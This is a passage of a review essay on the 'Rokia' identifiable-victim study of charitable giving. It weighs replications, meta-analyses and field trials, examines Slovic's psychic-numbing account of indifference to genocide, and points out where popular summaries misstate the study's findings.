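Maier and colleagues also repeated the lesson about the bias and found that it had no debiasing effect. This is only a weak test of the original claim, because their participants did not favour the identified victim to begin with.

Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, tested deliberation in a setting where there was a preference it could remove. They studied the singularity effect by comparing one identified child with eight identified children, all three years old and seriously ill with cancer. Participants could win a raffle prize worth about $30 and said how much of it they would donate.

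Some participants decided without further instructions. Others read instructions to consider the decision well and "rely on rational considerations only". A third set of participants rated how much four things should influence their decision: their empathy, the number of children, the scope of the problem, and how far they identified with the case. Moche and colleagues expected these ratings to draw attention to the number of children and so perhaps increase gifts to the group.

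The table shows average donations, with the two kinds of deliberation combined.

| Sample | Recipients | No instructions | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 245 people (shekels) | One child | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| | Eight children | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| Sweden, 655 people (kronor) | One child | 130.5 | 111.4 |
| | Eight children | 121.4 | 132.5 |

In Israel, deliberation significantly lowered gifts to the single child (p = .010), and the interaction was significant (p = .009, ηp² = .039). In Sweden, the averages moved in the same directions, but neither the interaction (p = .22) nor the fall in gifts to the single child (p = .116) was significant. The share of Swedes willing to give that child anything fell significantly, from 78 to 68 percent (p = .049).

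Moche and colleagues conclude that, as in the Rokia study, deliberation lowers giving to one child but does not reliably raise giving to a group. The first finding is fairly well supported, at least in Israel. The second is less clear, because gifts to the group rose in both countries. In Israel they rose by 13 shekels (p = .076), while gifts to the single child fell by 18. Across all participants, the average gift fell only from about 52 shekels to 49 in Israel and from about 126 kronor to 122 in Sweden. Deliberation may therefore have shifted giving towards the group more than it reduced giving overall.

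Two other results also make it hard to conclude that deliberation can only lower gifts, though neither is strong evidence. Among Israelis who read about eight children, 73 percent were willing to donate without instructions and 95 percent after being told to be rational, but this increase did not recur in Sweden. In Sweden, people who deliberated gave 21 kronor more to eight children than to one (p ≈ .04, calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations), but this comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

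People may also have guessed from the instructions what the researchers wanted. Someone told to be rational might give less to a single child just to comply, a kind of demand effect that worried Small and colleagues after their first experiment. The arithmetic task in the original Study 4 was less open to this objection because it did not mention donations. Moche and colleagues did not use that task, and Maier and colleagues repeated only Studies 1 and 3, so neither team retested the original result that was least likely to come from people guessing the study's purpose.

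Reminding people that they could spend their money on something else might also make them deliberate. Moche and three co-authors found in *Opportunity cost in monetary donation decisions to non-identified and identified victims* (2020) that such reminders reduced giving mainly to unidentified victims, the opposite of what happened in the Rokia study. Perhaps people kept giving to identified victims out of sympathy, but felt little for the others and so were more willing to keep their money when reminded of other uses for it.

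Deliberation can also give people a reason to donate. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond should also give money to save children far away. The researchers added the argument that people's preference for nearby victims is a product of evolution and does not justify ignoring distant ones.

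In their preregistered experiment, this argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single child in need. Small and colleagues had made people think about a bias, other victims or arithmetic, none of which is a reason to help a stranger. Their results may therefore depend on what people thought about, not only on whether they deliberated.

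## What the study is cited for, and whether wider evidence supports it

Outside psychology, the Rokia study is best known as the basis for advising fundraisers to show donors one person and leave out the numbers. Slovic has used it to help explain why people ignore genocide, and popular accounts cite it as evidence that reasoning makes people less generous. All three uses go beyond what the four experiments showed.

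### One person and no numbers

Small gave the fundraising advice herself. In a June 2007 article from Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007), she said that charities need a "simple, emotionally compelling message", ideally a picture or a story. She thought many charities mistakenly appealed to both emotion and reason. *Made to Stick* (Heath and Heath, 2007), a guide to memorable messages, had already brought Rokia to a wider audience that January by opening a chapter on emotion with her. A summary of the book on the website of the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division (UC ANR) gives the lesson as "People care about people, not numbers. (Remember Rokia.)"

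The advice against combining a victim's story with statistics rests on one experiment, Study 3, with 159 people. Participants read either all four facts about hunger or none, so the study can't show whether one fact would have reduced donations less than four. Stanford GSB therefore claimed more than the experiment shows when it wrote that people became less generous the more statistical information they received.

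A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found that identifying a victim raised giving slightly on average (r = .05). Individual gifts in Study 1 had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an effect of this size would add about 20 cents to the average gift. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $1.66 more than people who read statistics, and in Study 3 they gave $1.24 more.

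The effect may be larger than average for some appeals. In the meta-analysis, it was reliable mainly for single victims, and for appeals that showed a photograph of a child in poverty, concerned people with little responsibility for their need, or asked for money. Rokia's appeal had all of these features. But the Rokia study was one of the pooled studies, so its results contributed to this pattern.

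Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to allow for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. They found moderate evidence of this bias, and their estimate of the average effect was r = .002, equivalent to less than a cent on the scale of Study 1. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one (a Bayes factor of about 15). The three studies with the most statistical power had all found effects close to zero. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to give more to identified victims. It is weaker evidence about appeals like Rokia's, because the average also covers appeals that had no photograph or didn't concern a child.

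Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, tested the advice in a real fundraising campaign. A charity wrote to 25,797 previous donors about either one identifiable victim or a statistical victim, and the letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations. The recipients were giving their own money and did not know they were in an experiment, which makes the trial a better guide to fundraising than a survey on campus. But people who already support a charity may need less persuading, and anyone who threw the letter away unread would have diluted a difference between the two versions. The pooled average in the 2016 meta-analysis already includes this trial.

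Lesner and Rasmussen also found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced donors' gifts to other campaigns. If this is common, an appeal can raise money for its own campaign without increasing what people give overall.

The advice to leave out numbers is also broader than the evidence for it, because the statistics in the Rokia study described only the scale of the need. Karlan and Wood (2014) point this out in *The Effect of Effectiveness* and test the effect of giving donors evidence that a charity's work succeeds. For the test, Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small loans in poor countries, sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 previous donors in 2007 and 2008.

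The letters told a story about one person the charity had helped, and some added research findings. The LessWrong post *the effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving* quotes one mailing. Some donors read that a woman named Rita had "Five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees" and no other collateral. Others read instead that independent researchers had evaluated the charity with "the methodology routinely used in medicine".

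On average, the evidence changed neither the share of people who gave nor the amount. But the effect depended on how much donors had given before, according to *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. People who had previously given $100 or more gave an average of $92.17 without the evidence and $12.98 more when they read it. Among people who had given less than $100, the evidence reduced the share who donated by 1.4 percentage points, from 27.5 percent.

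Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about what their money achieves, and small donors about the good feeling of giving. Large donors may also have been more likely to read the letter, because the charity sent theirs first class in closed envelopes and small donors' letters by cheaper post in window envelopes. This would not explain why evidence discouraged small donors, however. A charity that depends on large gifts could lose money by leaving such evidence out.

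### Mass suffering and genocide

*If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) asks why people who would make great efforts to rescue one person do so little about mass murder. Slovic wrote it during the killings in Darfur, and he attributes the inaction to "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined for how rescue workers in Hiroshima shut off their feelings so they could keep working. Slovic argues that large numbers of deaths arouse little feeling, and that without feeling people don't act.

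He explains the idea with graphs that relate the number of lives at stake to the value people place on saving them. If every life counts equally, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one, and the graph is a straight line. But human senses respond less and less to each added unit of a stimulus. In some studies perceived brightness grows with the square root of a light's intensity, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people respond to deaths in the same way, the first life saved matters a great deal, but saving 88 people feels hardly different from saving 87.

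Slovic thought this could not fully explain indifference to genocide. If the curve only flattened, people would still care at least as much about a million deaths as about one. He therefore proposed a second curve, on which feeling is strongest for one victim, begins to decline at two and eventually collapses.

The Rokia study is part of his evidence, and he calls the low donations to the joint appeal its most discouraging result. But the study doesn't show the shape of either curve. It compared an appeal about one girl with an appeal about millions of people and tested no numbers in between, and those two appeals differed in much more than the number of victims. The joint appeal still asked for money for one child.

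Slovic also writes that feelings and donations were most closely related when people faced an identifiable victim. He leaves out that people who read about Rokia in Study 1 did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. This omission is serious because his theory requires feelings to weaken as the numbers grow.

Slovic's evidence about small groups comes from other experiments. He cites Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one child with eight, and a then-unpublished study he ran with Daniel Västfjäll and Ellen Peters. In the latter, Swedish students could give to Rokia, to a boy from Mali named Moussa, or to both children together. They gave less to the pair than to either child alone, and felt less positive about donating. The correlation between feelings and donations was .52 for each child alone and .19 for the pair.

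A replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, published in 2024, did not find this pattern. The analysis included 1,835 of the 2,003 American participants, who read about one sick child or eight and said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. They offered about the same for one child as for eight, and identifying the children did not change this (p = .64 for the interaction). They also did not report more distress over a single child. They offered less to children identified as Russian than to those identified as American.

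The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, since the average offer was already about $3, and about 36 percent of people who read about identified American children offered the full amount. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, however, found that the size of the victim group had a negative effect on helping. The meta-analysis covers many more designs than one replication, but publication bias can inflate this kind of average too.

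Even if sympathy declines as the number of victims grows, a private decision about $5 is very different from a government's decision to intervene in a foreign war. Slovic acknowledges the political obstacles and writes that his account needs further testing. It does not easily explain one of his own examples, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, after which private donations exceeded $1 billion despite the enormous number of victims. He credits vivid news coverage of individual people, but that coverage also reported the death toll. If statistics always weakened sympathy for individuals, donations should have been smaller.

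Sympathy for an individual can also be short-lived. In 2015, a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy, moved people who had paid little attention to the war's rising death toll, but their concern soon faded. This supports Slovic's conclusion that preventing genocide can't depend on feelings alone. He wants laws and institutions that compel governments to act, although he notes that the United States took 40 years to ratify the 1948 Genocide Convention. So he hopes deliberate reasoning will make up for weak feelings, even though reasoning reduced donations to Rokia.

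### Does reasoning make people less generous?

Popular accounts often simplify the results. *Made to Stick* describes Study 4 and concludes that "The mere act of calculation reduced people's charity." The book leaves out the people who read the statistics, whose gifts calculation did not reduce.

Every group in Study 4 was given a task, so the Heaths' book compares the results with donations in Study 3. The book also gives the average donation to Rokia after the calculations as $1.26, while the published paper gives $1.19. The book dates the research to 2004, so the Heaths may have worked from an earlier draft.

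*How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab, presents the same result as an increase, saying that people were 96 percent more generous to Rokia after answering the questions about feelings. Their average donation of $2.34 is nearly double $1.19, but $1.19 is the average people gave after doing calculations, not what they would normally give.

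The Decision Lab also reports that the lesson about the bias produced a "108% decrease" in gifts to Rokia, but a gift can't fall by more than 100 percent. The average fell from $2.83 to $1.36, or 52 percent. Dividing the $1.47 drop by the lower amount instead of the higher one gives 108 percent.

*Why we give*, an article for donors from the National Christian Foundation, misstates the study's explanation. It credits Small with concluding that people give less when they think broadly about a problem because they realize how little they can do. Small and colleagues thought this drop-in-the-bucket explanation could account for only part of the effect. A charity that believed the article might respond by showing donors how much a small gift achieves, which might not help if the statistics had weakened their sympathy.

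Jarrett's short account for the British Psychological Society, *We're more generous to a suffering individual than the needy masses* (2007), correctly explained that the gap closed because people gave less to the individual, not because they gave more to everyone else.

Lindauer and colleagues, including Slovic and Singer, tested Singer's argument about the drowning child, which is meant to increase giving. Accepting that argument gives people a reason to donate, while solving an arithmetic problem doesn't. The lesson about Baby Jessica may lead people to distrust their sympathy, but it offers nothing to replace it.

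The researchers recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed attention and speed checks. Participants had a chance to win $100 and said how much of it they would give to a highly rated charity working on global poverty.

| What people read first | Average offer |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| A picture and short description of Aisha, a girl in Chad | $45.51 |
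| The argument, then Aisha | $47.40 |
| Aisha, then the argument | $43.94 |

The argument raised the average offer by $6.17, or 17 percent (p = .036 in a one-tailed test for an increase). The more usual two-tailed test would give about .07, so the evidence is fairly weak. The appeals with the argument alone and with Aisha alone did not differ significantly, but this doesn't mean they were equally effective. The standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from about $3 in favour of the argument to about $10 in favour of Aisha.

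The comparison group is also a problem. Both appeals opened with the same paragraph about child poverty, disease and aid agencies that know how to help, while people in the comparison group went straight to the question about donating. Some of the $6.17 may therefore have come from the description of the need rather than the argument. A fairer test would give everyone the opening paragraph and show the argument to only half of them.

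Adding the argument to Aisha's appeal did not significantly change offers, whichever came first, whereas adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations. Lindauer and colleagues suggest that different kinds of rational appeal may have different effects. But Hart and colleagues, who also asked people to promise prize money, found that adding statistics did not reduce the amounts promised.

People who read the argument also reported being more upset than people who read no appeal, and Lindauer and colleagues accept that the argument may have worked partly or entirely through emotion. They suggest that an argument could have a longer-lasting effect than a picture because it can change how people think about their duties, but they measured donations only once, straight after people read the appeals.
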